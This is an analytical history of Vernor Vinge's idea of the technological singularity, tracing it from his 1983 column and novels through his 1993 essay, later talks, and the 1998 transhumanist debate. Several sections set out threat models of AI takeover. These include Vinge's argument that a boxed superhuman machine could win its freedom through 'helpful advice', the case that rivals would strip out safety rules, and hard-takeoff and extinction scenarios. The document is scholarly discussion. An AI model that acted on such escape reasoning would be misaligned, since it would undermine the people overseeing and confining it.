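Vinge took his first example of the effect from his own field, science fiction. He wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He argued that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world remains intelligible. Von Neumann had feared nuclear war as the chief danger of technology, but Vinge, as a novelist, treated it as a way to postpone the singularity.

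He does not say in this passage whether the new intelligences would obey people, help them or harm them. The only word that suggests dread is "haunts", which he applies to writers. Popular Science headlined its obituary *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*, but in the sentences it quotes from the column, he is predicting a future that people cannot understand rather than giving a warning.

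History of Information also reports that Vinge used "singularity" to name the creation of the first ultraintelligent machine. "Ultraintelligent machine" is Good's term, and it is too narrow. Vinge's phrase "intelligences greater than our own" would include a person with an amplified brain, the character he had been unable to write about in the 1960s.

### The empty planet in *Marooned in Realtime*

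Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* ran in *Analog* and came out as a book in 1986. Walton (2009), in *Murder in deep time*, calls it the book that introduced the singularity. It was the first of Vinge's novels to do so, but his column came three years earlier. Vinge got around the writer's problem by writing about the people who missed the event.

They missed it because they were inside "bobbles", impenetrable mirrored spheres in which time stands still, so a person can come out centuries later without having aged. Everyone whose bobble bursts after a certain date in the twenty-third century finds the earth empty. About three hundred people are left, according to a reader's review of *Marooned in Realtime* (BigEnk, 2025).

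Even a slightly later departure made a large difference to what the survivors own. Those who entered their bobbles last have spaceships, thought-controlled machines and private arsenals larger than those of whole twentieth-century countries. According to Brand, the survivors work out that innovations that had once taken years were arriving in months and then in days, until the record stops. Vinge did include runaway acceleration here, as the last thing anyone saw before the disappearance.

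His characters disagree about what happened next:

- **War.** If private citizens owned such arsenals, a single conflict might have killed everyone.
- **Alien attack.** Della Lu, one of the survivors, has spent most of nine thousand years exploring the galaxy alone. She found that intelligent life is extremely rare, and that two other civilisations had vanished in a similar way. Something may be hunting them.
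- **A singularity.** Humanity may have passed to a higher form of existence at the height of its technical progress. If other species do the same, that would explain why astronomers see no sign of them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

The evidence does not show which of these explanations is right. One would expect to find two more vanished civilisations if aliens hunt them down, but also if advanced species tend to destroy themselves or leave. The rapid progress at the end could have produced a superhuman mind or a superhuman weapon, and Lu brought back no proof of either.

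Some readers nevertheless treat the question as settled. Walton writes that everyone disappeared in a singularity, and SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes an earth left behind by an evolving humanity. Vinge's characters argue for this view but have no way to confirm it. They define the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied" (quoted by Brand), and add that the new models are beyond human intelligence. If so, the survivors could not expect to recognize the answer even if they had the evidence.

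One of the survivors, Marta Korolev, is also murdered. Someone tampers with the computers so that she is left behind when the others jump forward in time, and she dies alone on the empty planet. The detective, Wil Brierson, finds the culprit by reasoning about human motives, but he can't use that method to explain why the rest of humanity disappeared.

Marta and her partner Yelén have spent fifty million years collecting survivors to rebuild civilisation and ultimately create a singularity of their own. They think they were unlucky to miss the first one, but they do not know whether it was survivable. Superhuman minds, if they arose, might have carried humanity to a higher existence or wiped it out, and either would have left the planet empty.

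In an afterword, Vinge told readers that he expected a real singularity. According to Brand, he predicted it within their lifetimes, some two centuries earlier than in the novel. The later date probably served the plot. Vinge told Blaschke that one way around the writer's problem is a disaster large enough to set technology back. In *The Peace War* (1984), the novel's predecessor, a world authority holds technology back by force.

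The novelist Jo Walton, who read the book in 1987, recalled in a 2008 essay for Reactor that the afterword astonished her. She had thought the singularity was a terrific idea for a story but too silly for anyone to believe. She objects that technologies level off. Someone in 1950 could have noticed that people's top travel speed had risen in a century from twenty miles an hour to faster than sound, and extrapolated to faster than light by 1983, but jets in 2008 were only slightly faster than in 1950.

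This is a good argument against trusting a steep curve. It is weaker against the 1983 column, where the change comes from creating a greater intelligence and does not require any particular curve to continue. To refute the column's argument, Walton would need a reason to think that machine intelligence or amplified human intelligence will level off before it passes the human level.

### Hostile and indifferent minds

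In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge found a way to bring superhuman minds into a story. He divided the galaxy into Zones of Thought, regions where nature sets different limits on how well minds and machines can work. Superhuman intelligence is impossible around the Earth, but superhuman minds called Powers exist in the outermost region. Vinge described the Zones to Blaschke as a "very tunable restriction on progress". In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, the philosopher Max More admired them as a clever way of writing science fiction in the face of the singularity.

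Human researchers wake one of these minds, the Blight, without knowing what it is, and it destroys every civilisation in its path. Most of the other Powers take little interest in lesser creatures, though one helps the heroes. According to the magazine Reason, Vinge handles the singularity "obliquely" in this novel and in *Marooned in Realtime*, through human characters. He still did not try to describe a Power's thoughts from the inside.

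The Blight is poor evidence of how likely Vinge thought such a mind to be, because a space adventure needs a villain. The indifferent Powers are better evidence of his views, because the plot would have worked without them. They suggest that he did not expect greater intelligence to bring either concern for human beings or hatred of them.

### What the word meant by 1992

Vinge's definition in this period requires both superhuman intelligence and a limit on prediction. By his 1983 wording, the arrival of superhuman minds would hardly count as a singularity if people could still forecast events as well as before, because the comparison with a black hole would have no point. Vinge confirmed this reading when he told Blaschke that the advance deserves the name because the world after it is unknowable. Unpredictability alone would not be enough either. In the *Locus* interview, he distinguished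 his idea from von Neumann's by saying that, for him, the fundamental cause was the creation of something smarter than human.

The runaway appears in Vinge's 1986 novel, but the definition does not require it. Loss of control over machines also appears only in his fiction, as the stray program in "True Names" and as the Blight.

Vinge's reasoning does, however, require people to lose the lead in invention, which is part of human primacy. The world becomes unknowable only if superhuman minds influence it. If people locked the first such mind in a laboratory and ignored everything it told them, the next century would be no harder to predict than before. Vinge included this influence in his argument when he said that the creative impetus would no longer be human. People might still be able to switch the machines off or decide which of the inventions to use.

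Vinge had not yet said whether people should welcome the singularity. In his fiction, the Korolevs spend fifty million years trying to bring one about, while the researchers who wake the Blight are killed.

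## Vinge's 1993 essay and his later comments on it

In March 1993 Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In it he considered whether people could live through a singularity, a question the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* could not answer. *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), that winter.

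The essay's subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In the abstract, Vinge predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He then asks whether people can avoid this and, if not, whether they can guide events so that they survive. He never defines "the human era", but he seems to mean the period in which the leading minds are human. He can't mean the existence of the species, since he thinks people might outlive the era.

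### Four routes and a date

Vinge lists four ways in which technology might produce a superhuman mind:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as one superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.

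Vinge counts the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, but the four routes are not independent. The first three all need better computer hardware, as he points out, and would fail together if hardware stopped improving. If the routes were independent and each had an even chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be fifteen in sixteen.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous few decades. The writer Charles Platt had teased him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year period in the abstract ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

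Vinge thought that powerful hardware would not be enough, because the software would probably take many failed attempts. He therefore expected machines to become self-aware only after their hardware was substantially more powerful than a human brain. If so, the first program that worked would immediately have more computing power than it needed, which makes a sudden start more likely.

### What belongs to the definition

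Vinge expects superhuman minds to speed up progress and to create still more intelligent minds in still less time. He compares this with the rise of human beings. Other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argues that a mind that could run these imagined tests much faster still would be as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

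In this answer, Vinge writes that the change will throw away all the previous rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The sentence begins "From the human point of view", so he is describing how the change looks to people rather than claiming that nobody at all will be in control. The 2013 reprint lacks those first words and speaks of throwing away "all the human rules". Since the opening of the reprint matches the magazine version, the cut probably dates from 1993.

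Vinge then says it is fair to call "this event" a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Like his 1983 wording, this definition concerns the prediction limit and does not mention control. The abstract is further evidence against defining the singularity as loss of control, even though "this event" could grammatically refer to the whole uncontrollable runaway rather than to the creation of the first superhuman mind. In the abstract, Vinge asks whether people can guide events once the singularity has become unavoidable, and that question would be pointless if the word already meant that they could not.

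Vinge gives two different accounts of the essence of the singularity. He first writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", to distinguish his idea from von Neumann's accelerating but ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, he thinks, people would get more technical riches than they could ever absorb. Some pages later, he describes a future in which computers are very powerful but nothing ever wakes up, and says it lacks "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

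The two answers agree as long as superhuman minds always start a runaway, and Vinge saw "no reason" why they would not. If people built one superhuman mind that couldn't design a better one, it would be a singularity only by his first answer. Good likewise assumed in his 1965 argument that each machine could improve on the last. Vinge does not call loss of control the essence of the singularity in either answer.

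### Nobody's tool

Vinge quotes Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine and says that Good captured the essence of the runaway but did not pursue "its most disturbing consequences". He writes that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The complaint is fair to the 1965 paper, where Good makes docility a condition but says almost nothing about how to meet it. It is less fair to Good's work as a whole, because he had mentioned human extermination in a 1959 report that Vinge does not cite.

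The comparison with rabbits is also weaker than it looks. Rabbits did not design people or choose people's goals, whereas engineers would have at least some say in the first machine's goals. Intelligence alone doesn't determine who serves whom, since many civil servants have worked for less intelligent ministers. Vinge needed to show that people could not keep such a machine in their service by choosing its goals or locking it up, and he tries to do so later in the essay.

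### Signs of its coming, and of its failure

Vinge expected visible signs that the singularity was approaching. He predicted that machines would replace people in increasingly high-level jobs, until only a small elite did the truly productive work and the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to enter the general culture, but by 1993 it seemed to him to take more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he aged.

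Vinge writes that the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagines them protesting that all their earlier models were "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters. He offers only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or a day later. He calls his technological optimism "rampant" but adds that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

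He also took seriously the possibility that it would not happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against thinking machines. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build such machines. Most of those who attended rejected arguments like these, but they disagreed about how powerful the brain is. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

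If hardware kept improving, even the factor of ten billion would only delay a singularity. With computing power doubling every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes about fifteen years and a factor of ten billion about fifty. Vinge thought a singularity might never come because hardware might stop improving. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and if people could not automate the design work, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

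The result would be superb signal processing, but no machine would wake up. Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted such an end in 1969, and had said that transhuman intelligence would prove him wrong if it were developed.

### Why a ban would fail

Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thinks progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it. Each advance in automation brings such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argues, that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He mentions the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against making a machine "in the form of the mind of man" as a ban that works in fiction.

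Von Neumann had made much the same argument about technology in general. Vinge's version has its own difficulty, because he also says that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. If so, the first country to build one would lose control along with everyone else and gain no advantage, and a government that believed Vinge would have no reason to race to build one.

Vinge can answer that the race is for "every advance in automation", not only the last one. A machine slightly better than the current ones is still a useful tool, so each government has a reason to take the next step, and nobody knows which step will be the last safe one. A government might also disbelieve the warning, or believe it but expect its rivals not to. These are good reasons to expect a ban to be difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. Governments that shared the fear and could inspect each other's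 work might agree to stop well short of the danger, though Vinge does not discuss inspection.

### Drexler's proposal and the prisoner who thinks faster

The engineer Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology widely known with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, thought people could use superhuman machines safely. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that such machines would come soon and threaten the human status quo, but argued that people could restrict them with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced and use only what was safe. Vinge calls this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

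Vinge replies that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asks readers to imagine that they are locked in their houses, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he says, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The table converts the masters' time into the prisoners' time.

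| Time for the masters | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19,000 years |

Five years of plotting by the prisoner would take about two and a half minutes of the masters' time. If the masters left the prisoner running over a week's holiday, it would have more time to think than has passed since people began farming. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner.

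The speed gives the prisoner time to think but little new information. If the masters take a minute to type a reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for it, and learns about the masters only as fast as they reveal themselves. They can also pause the prisoner's thinking between questions. A prisoner with no link to the outside could not escape just by thinking, however long it went on.

But the masters of a superhuman machine would want its advice, and once they acted on that advice, the machine could affect the world. Vinge's argument therefore shows that confinement becomes less safe as the masters use the machine more, but not that every use is unsafe.

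Drexler's side is strongest for questions where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. People may be unable to find the two large primes that multiply to make a given number, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. A simple program can likewise check every line of a mathematical proof, however clever its author. A new drug or a plan for the economy is harder to check, because people can test it only by using it.

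Vinge (2005) accepted part of this, though he was discussing ordinary software rather than prisoners. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, his notes for a computing conference, he urged programmers to prove programs correct wherever they could, but guessed that this would remain possible only in extremely constrained applications. If he was right, Drexler's method would work only for a narrow class of questions, and competitors would be tempted to ask questions outside it.

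Vinge thinks the prisoner example is too mild. He calls a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman" and contrasts it with "strong superhumanity", which would be a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. A strongly superhuman prisoner might find a way out that its masters could not understand even if someone explained it.

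### Why rivals would remove the rules

The other kind of confinement is to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people. Vinge thinks that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous version.

The strength of Vinge's argument depends on how much the rules limit a machine's ability. A machine forbidden to deceive its owner would lose a little in negotiations, but one forbidden to do anything whose effects people could not foresee would lose most of its value. Buyers also value obedience. Brakes add weight to a car, but no manufacturer has gained by leaving them out, because the driver is the person most likely to die. The argument is more convincing when the person who removes the rules expects to gain while someone else bears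 the risk, or when two armies are so evenly matched that a small advantage would decide the war.

Vinge still calls the Asimov dream "a wonderful one". He imagines a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could satisfy its owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. People would live among benevolent gods in a universe they never really understood, though one of Vinge's own wishes might be to become one of those gods. He could therefore imagine people losing the ability to predict the future without losing control of the machines.

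### How bad it could be

Vinge asks how bad the post-human era could be if people can neither prevent nor confine the singularity, and answers "pretty bad". He says the human race might become extinct. He also cites Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments with such machines might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. In that case the machines would be perfectly obedient, and the danger would come from the governments that owned them.

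Vinge writes that extinction may not be the scariest possibility, and asks readers to think of how people treat animals. He expects that a post-human world would still have jobs for minds of about human ability, inside devices or as minor parts of larger minds. Some would only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Perhaps none would be flesh and blood, yet they could be the nearest thing left to humanity.

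Vinge contrasts this with the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembers hearing attributed to Good in the 1960s but could not trace to any publication: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The ordinary golden rule has an obvious benefit, because a person treated well today may return the favour tomorrow. A mouse can't return the favour, and a person who spares it has no way to make a superhuman mind notice. Vinge calls the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and says most of his friends do not believe it, because the benefit is "so hard to articulate".

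A mind that does not know whether it is the greatest one around might benefit from following the rule. Because it might one day meet its superior, it has some interest in a world where the strong treat the weak well, though its own good behaviour does little to bring that world about. Vinge suggests, more modestly, that if humans managed to follow the rule, that would be some evidence that such kindness is possible in this universe. The way people treat animals is not an encouraging sign that they can.

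Vinge closes this part of the essay by qualifying his claim that the singularity is inevitable. He compares it to an avalanche, since even the largest begins with something small. Because people start the singularity, he argues, they can set its initial conditions and make it less harmful, although it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. He thus allows people some control before the process runs away, but hardly any afterwards.

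### A safer route that he came to doubt

Vinge hoped that people could guide the singularity toward a better outcome through intelligence amplification, the improvement of human minds by joining them to computers or to one another. He thought this would be much easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in creating the human mind. He judged that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test that existed then.

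Vinge proposed several projects that a computer science department could start at once. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a person and a computer. Artists could work with graphics programs as partners rather than as labour-saving tools, and programs that advise people could take more guidance from their users. In the longer term, he thought that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all and might bring on the singularity first.

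Vinge had hoped that this discussion would yield some clearly safer approaches. "Alas", he writes, all he can be sure of is that the proposals may give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon", in the words of the magazine version. Such a mind would inherit no taste for violence, but it would also inherit no affection for children or friends, and Vinge does not weigh that loss.

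### The best case

Finally, Vinge supposes that people could have the singularity they wanted. Human beings would become their own successors, and memory of their origins would soften any injustice. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People could live as long as the universe lasted, in a golden age of continuing progress.

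The word "appearance" matters because even in the best world Vinge can imagine, unaltered humans do not rule, and someone kindly lets them think they do. Those who enhance themselves may keep power, but he doubts that they will still be themselves. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a tape loop more than a person, while one that kept growing might feel no kinship with its original self. If minds can also copy and merge parts of themselves, and exchange thoughts far faster than speech, the idea of a separate self begins to fail.

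This is why Vinge says the problem is both that humankind would lose its central place and that the new era would contradict people's deepest ideas of what it is to be someone, "no matter how cleverly and benignly" they brought it about. He writes that the new era fits many of our happiest dreams from one angle but is a lot like his worst case from another. He concludes that it is too different "to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of isolated, unchanging minds that communicate slowly.

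Vinge thinks some ethical notions would still apply, and that much of what people value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. If superhuman minds killed everyone next year, the victims would be ordinary separate people, and the killing would still clearly be evil by ordinary moral standards. Those standards fail mainly in the successful case, where minds have merged and grown so much that it is unclear who has benefited.

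### Fast and slow transitions

In September 1998, during a debate on his concept, Vinge complained that discussions of it usually spread to quite different things. In a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, he reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The shape of the world afterwards, he wrote, was "not at all specified or restricted". Neither point requires a runaway or a loss of control, and "less understandable" is milder than "impenetrable", the word he used in 1983.

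He also ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt transition, that began in networks of tiny processors spread through everyday objects. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its machines as one compound creature. Vinge expected Metaman to arrive gently. He recalled that an audience member at the 1982 panel where he spoke had said this version of the singularity happened centuries ago.

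Vinge annotated his essay in 2003, and the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* later reprinted it with his comments as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). In the comments, he kept the window of 2005 to 2030. He also wrote that the original had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that people may build enough hardware but never learn to organise it. He half-seriously proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under that law, if computing power rose from a million units to a trillion, software would become only twice as effective.

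Vinge also distinguished takeoffs by speed: "the transition to superhuman control" takes a few hundred hours in a hard takeoff and decades or even more than a century in a soft one. The most nightmarish hard takeoff, in his view, would be an arms race between two states, which might surrender all human judgment to "some very destructive goals" in its last few hours. A soft takeoff would leave time to plan and experiment.

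Vinge came closest to making loss of control part of the idea when he wrote of a "transition to superhuman control". He used the phrase when discussing how fast the change might be, and he did not change the essay's definition. But he evidently expected both kinds of takeoff to end with superhuman minds in charge. He thought planning would improve the chance that people did well under them.

By 2005 Vinge was willing to say openly, in a talk to a futurist conference, that there were many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff (Vinge 2005, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*). But he headed his notes on a hard takeoff "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing". He now thought that amplification might let researchers keep up with events and give them "some thoughtful consideration and control", even if it did not slow them down. His friend Mike Gannis still warned that enhanced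 people would keep their bloody instincts. Vinge accepted this and proposed to reduce the danger by doing the research in public and spreading its benefits as widely as possible.

In April of the same year, however, Vinge still had the fears he described in 1993. He repeated the analogy with animals and thought it very likely that unpleasant jobs would remain for creatures about as intelligent as humans.

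### The "most likely non-catastrophic outcome"

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) defined the singularity as the point at which people create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He said that what came afterwards would be as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

In the talk, Vinge called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". Stewart Brand's summary shortens this to "the most likely outcome", which is a stronger forecast, because under Vinge's wording a catastrophe such as nuclear war could be more likely than a singularity. Vinge's phrase also sounds more optimistic than he meant it to, since he had told the 2005 conference that "the Singularity itself could be catastrophic".

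The rest of the talk was about worlds without one. The failure would begin with software projects so disastrous that their sponsors could only walk away. Demand for better chips would fall, manufacturers would slow down, and hardware would stop improving before it reached any physical limit. By 2040, he joked, elderly nerds would be wandering around old people's homes asking where the singularity was. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and sketched three futures that might follow:

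- **A return to MADness.** Nuclear powers again threaten each other with mutual assured destruction, and environmental stress makes war more likely.
- **The golden age.** Population falls peacefully, and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living.
- **The wheel of time.** Natural or man-made disasters bring civilisation down again and again, and it recovers each time, unless one of them kills everyone.

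Vinge found the third much more plausible than the second, and argued that self-sufficient settlements away from the earth were the best hope of long-term survival. In 1993 he had pictured a world without a singularity as a golden age with no progress, but by 2007 he thought it would probably be dangerous. He therefore grew friendlier towards the singularity partly because he had become gloomier about the alternatives. His reasoning resembles Good's 1965 claim that human survival depended on the machine.

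### From 2008 to 2018

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted an issue to the singularity and closed it with Vinge's essay "Signs of the Singularity". He again expected the singularity by 2030, provided people avoided a catastrophe. He added a fifth route to the singularity, "Digital Gaia", in which the network of processors embedded in everyday objects becomes a superhuman being. He thought computers would probably be as smart as humans at some point, but only briefly.

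Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reported that Vinge thought a hard takeoff probable, but in the passage it quotes, he argues only for its "possibility". He imagines a research group that finally gets an experiment right and transforms the world within hours. He takes this seriously because malicious software can spread extremely fast and because early humans changed things far faster than other animals could.

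He also allowed for a singularity that people might not notice. If humanity and its networks gradually became a superhuman being, he wrote, there might be no explicit evidence of it, and people could still argue about whether it had happened. This possibility is hard to reconcile with the 1993 essay, in which the change throws away all the rules, but it fits the definition based on superhuman intelligence, since a mind can be superhuman without anyone recognising it.

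The futurist David Orban interviewed him the same year. Vinge said he believed more strongly than most people that nobody can see past the event horizon, and compared humans with a goldfish trying to understand the interview. But he thought that if the transition took years, what people did would affect the outcome, "hopefully in beneficial ways".

Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied artificial intelligence that he still expected the singularity on the same dates and knew no more than before about the world after it. He now compared it with the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, and wondered whether the first new minds would leave room for others. He had some hope that something like humanity could guide further progress if amplification was gradual, but he did not think abrupt amplification would be especially safe.

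He also gave superhuman minds a selfish reason to keep people around. Disasters can happen to any kind of creature, he said, and humans are "the all-purpose backup". This is the kind of benefit he could not find for the Meta-Golden Rule, but it would do less for people than kindness would, because a few thousand of them on a reservation might be enough of a backup.

Singularity Weblog published an interview with Vinge, headlined "We Can Surpass the Wildest Dreams of Optimism", before his novel *The Children of the Sky* came out in October 2011. He had said as much about human achievement in 1993, when he described the best case. In *time will tell*, an interview for *3:AM Magazine*, Marshall asked him for the various definitions of a technological singularity. Vinge gave just one, "the rise of superhuman intelligence via technology", and then listed his five routes.

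Vinge gave nearly the same definition in Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity* (2018). He said that if such a development was possible, he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030, and only a catastrophe that ended civilisation could prevent or postpone it. He died in March 2024.

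## Transhumanists adopt the word, 1988–2004

Some of Vinge's keenest readers were transhumanists, people who favour using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Vinge had asked how people might survive the end of the human era, but many transhumanists looked forward to it. They could draw on an argument the roboticist Hans Moravec had made in his book *Mind Children* in 1988, five years before Vinge's essay.

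### Machines as children

Moravec described intelligent machines as the children of human minds. He expected them to work for people for a while and then go their own way, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about their makers. A person who did not want to fade away could join the machines. In one passage, a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, a procedure transhumanists came to call uploading.

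Moravec based his timetable on a comparison with animal evolution. In the abstract of his talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that the best computer-controlled robots were on a level with the simpler invertebrates. He expected machines as competent as reptiles to become possible within the decade, and robots that learn like mammals within the next half century.

Marvin Minsky reached a similar conclusion by starting with medicine. In his *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he argued that people would replace worn-out organs one at a time until they came to the brain, which he thought badly needed improving. Experiments on memory suggested that people learn no more than about two bits per second over any long period. At that rate, someone learning for twelve hours a day for a century would take in about three billion bits, less than a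 compact disc held in 1994. Minsky thought an artificial brain could hold far more and think a million times faster. He wrote that by making such replacements, "we'll be making ourselves into machines".

Minsky therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace people, since doing so treats "us" and "them" as rivals. He answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children." He described the end of human primacy and welcomed it, though the article does not use the word "singularity".

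The argument depends on two premises: that the valuable part of a person is how the mind works, which a machine could reproduce in another material, and that parents have no reason to resent children who surpass them. If both are true, humans lose first place only in the way every generation does.

The problem with the word "children" is that it covers two very different cases. A patient who replaces her brain piece by piece may still be the same person afterwards, but a robot built with a new mind does not continue any earlier person's life. Human children resemble their parents because they share their parents' genes and needs and grow up in their care. A robot shares with people only what its builders manage to put into it, and if they put in nothing that people value, calling it a child does not make up for the loss. Human parents also expect to die before their children inherit, whereas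 robots might succeed people who are still healthy and do not want to be replaced.

Minsky saw part of this problem. He asked what the mind-children should know and who should decide their attributes, but did not answer. When he presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three-quarters of the people seemed to think that human lives were already long enough, but his scientist friends said they could use many centuries of life.

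### The Extropians and the "singularitarians"

Enthusiasts for such ideas gathered around *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More and T. O. Morrow started in 1988, and around a mailing list from 1991. "Extropy" plays on "entropy", the tendency towards decay, which Extropians hoped living beings could defy indefinitely. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter in a book by the journalist Tom Ough, the group included people who later helped to create cryptocurrency, the Swedish researchers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, and a young self-taught American, Eliezer Yudkowsky (Ough, 2025). In his statement of Extropian principles, More called for "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", so Vinge's idea reached people who already expected radical change to be good for them.

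In 1991 one of them, Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. This definition could include people who dreaded it. Extropians later used the word to mean a "friend of the Singularity", someone who acts to bring it about, and Yudkowsky adopted this sense in his "Singularitarian Principles" of 2000. Vinge clearly fit the 1991 definition, but he would hardly have fit the later one, because he expected the singularity without being sure that he wanted it.

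The new word for believers implied approval of the singularity but left open what "singularity" meant. The Extropians soon found that they disagreed about that too.

### The debate of 1998

In the summer of 1998 Robin Hanson tried to get them to discuss one definition at a time. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) announced that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings. The thirteen who replied included More, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick. Vinge answered each of them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) also lists invitations to Minsky, Moravec and Good, who wrote privately that year that people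 were lemmings. None of the three sent a comment.

Bostrom began by identifying three claims in Vinge's writings: that progress would become almost vertical, that superhuman intelligence would arise, and that nobody could predict what came after. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third turned out false, people should say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought that without an answer people would misunderstand one another.

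Vinge replied that near-vertical progress was only "a plausible side effect" of creating superhuman intelligence. He also said that he had wanted the word to convey, among other things, a prediction horizon, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He thus left the runaway out of the concept, settling a point on which his 1993 essay had been inconsistent.

Nielsen thought Vinge was assuming a "Dominant AI" when he spoke of the end of the human era, meaning an AI that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant. Nielsen considered this far from certain. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to rule, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. People and bacteria can both claim to be the earth's dominant species, because they occupy different niches. Vinge agreed that humans and superhumans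 might live side by side, though he worried that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might be left in the human niche. He could not have conceded this so easily if his definition had included loss of human control.

### Objections to the prediction limit

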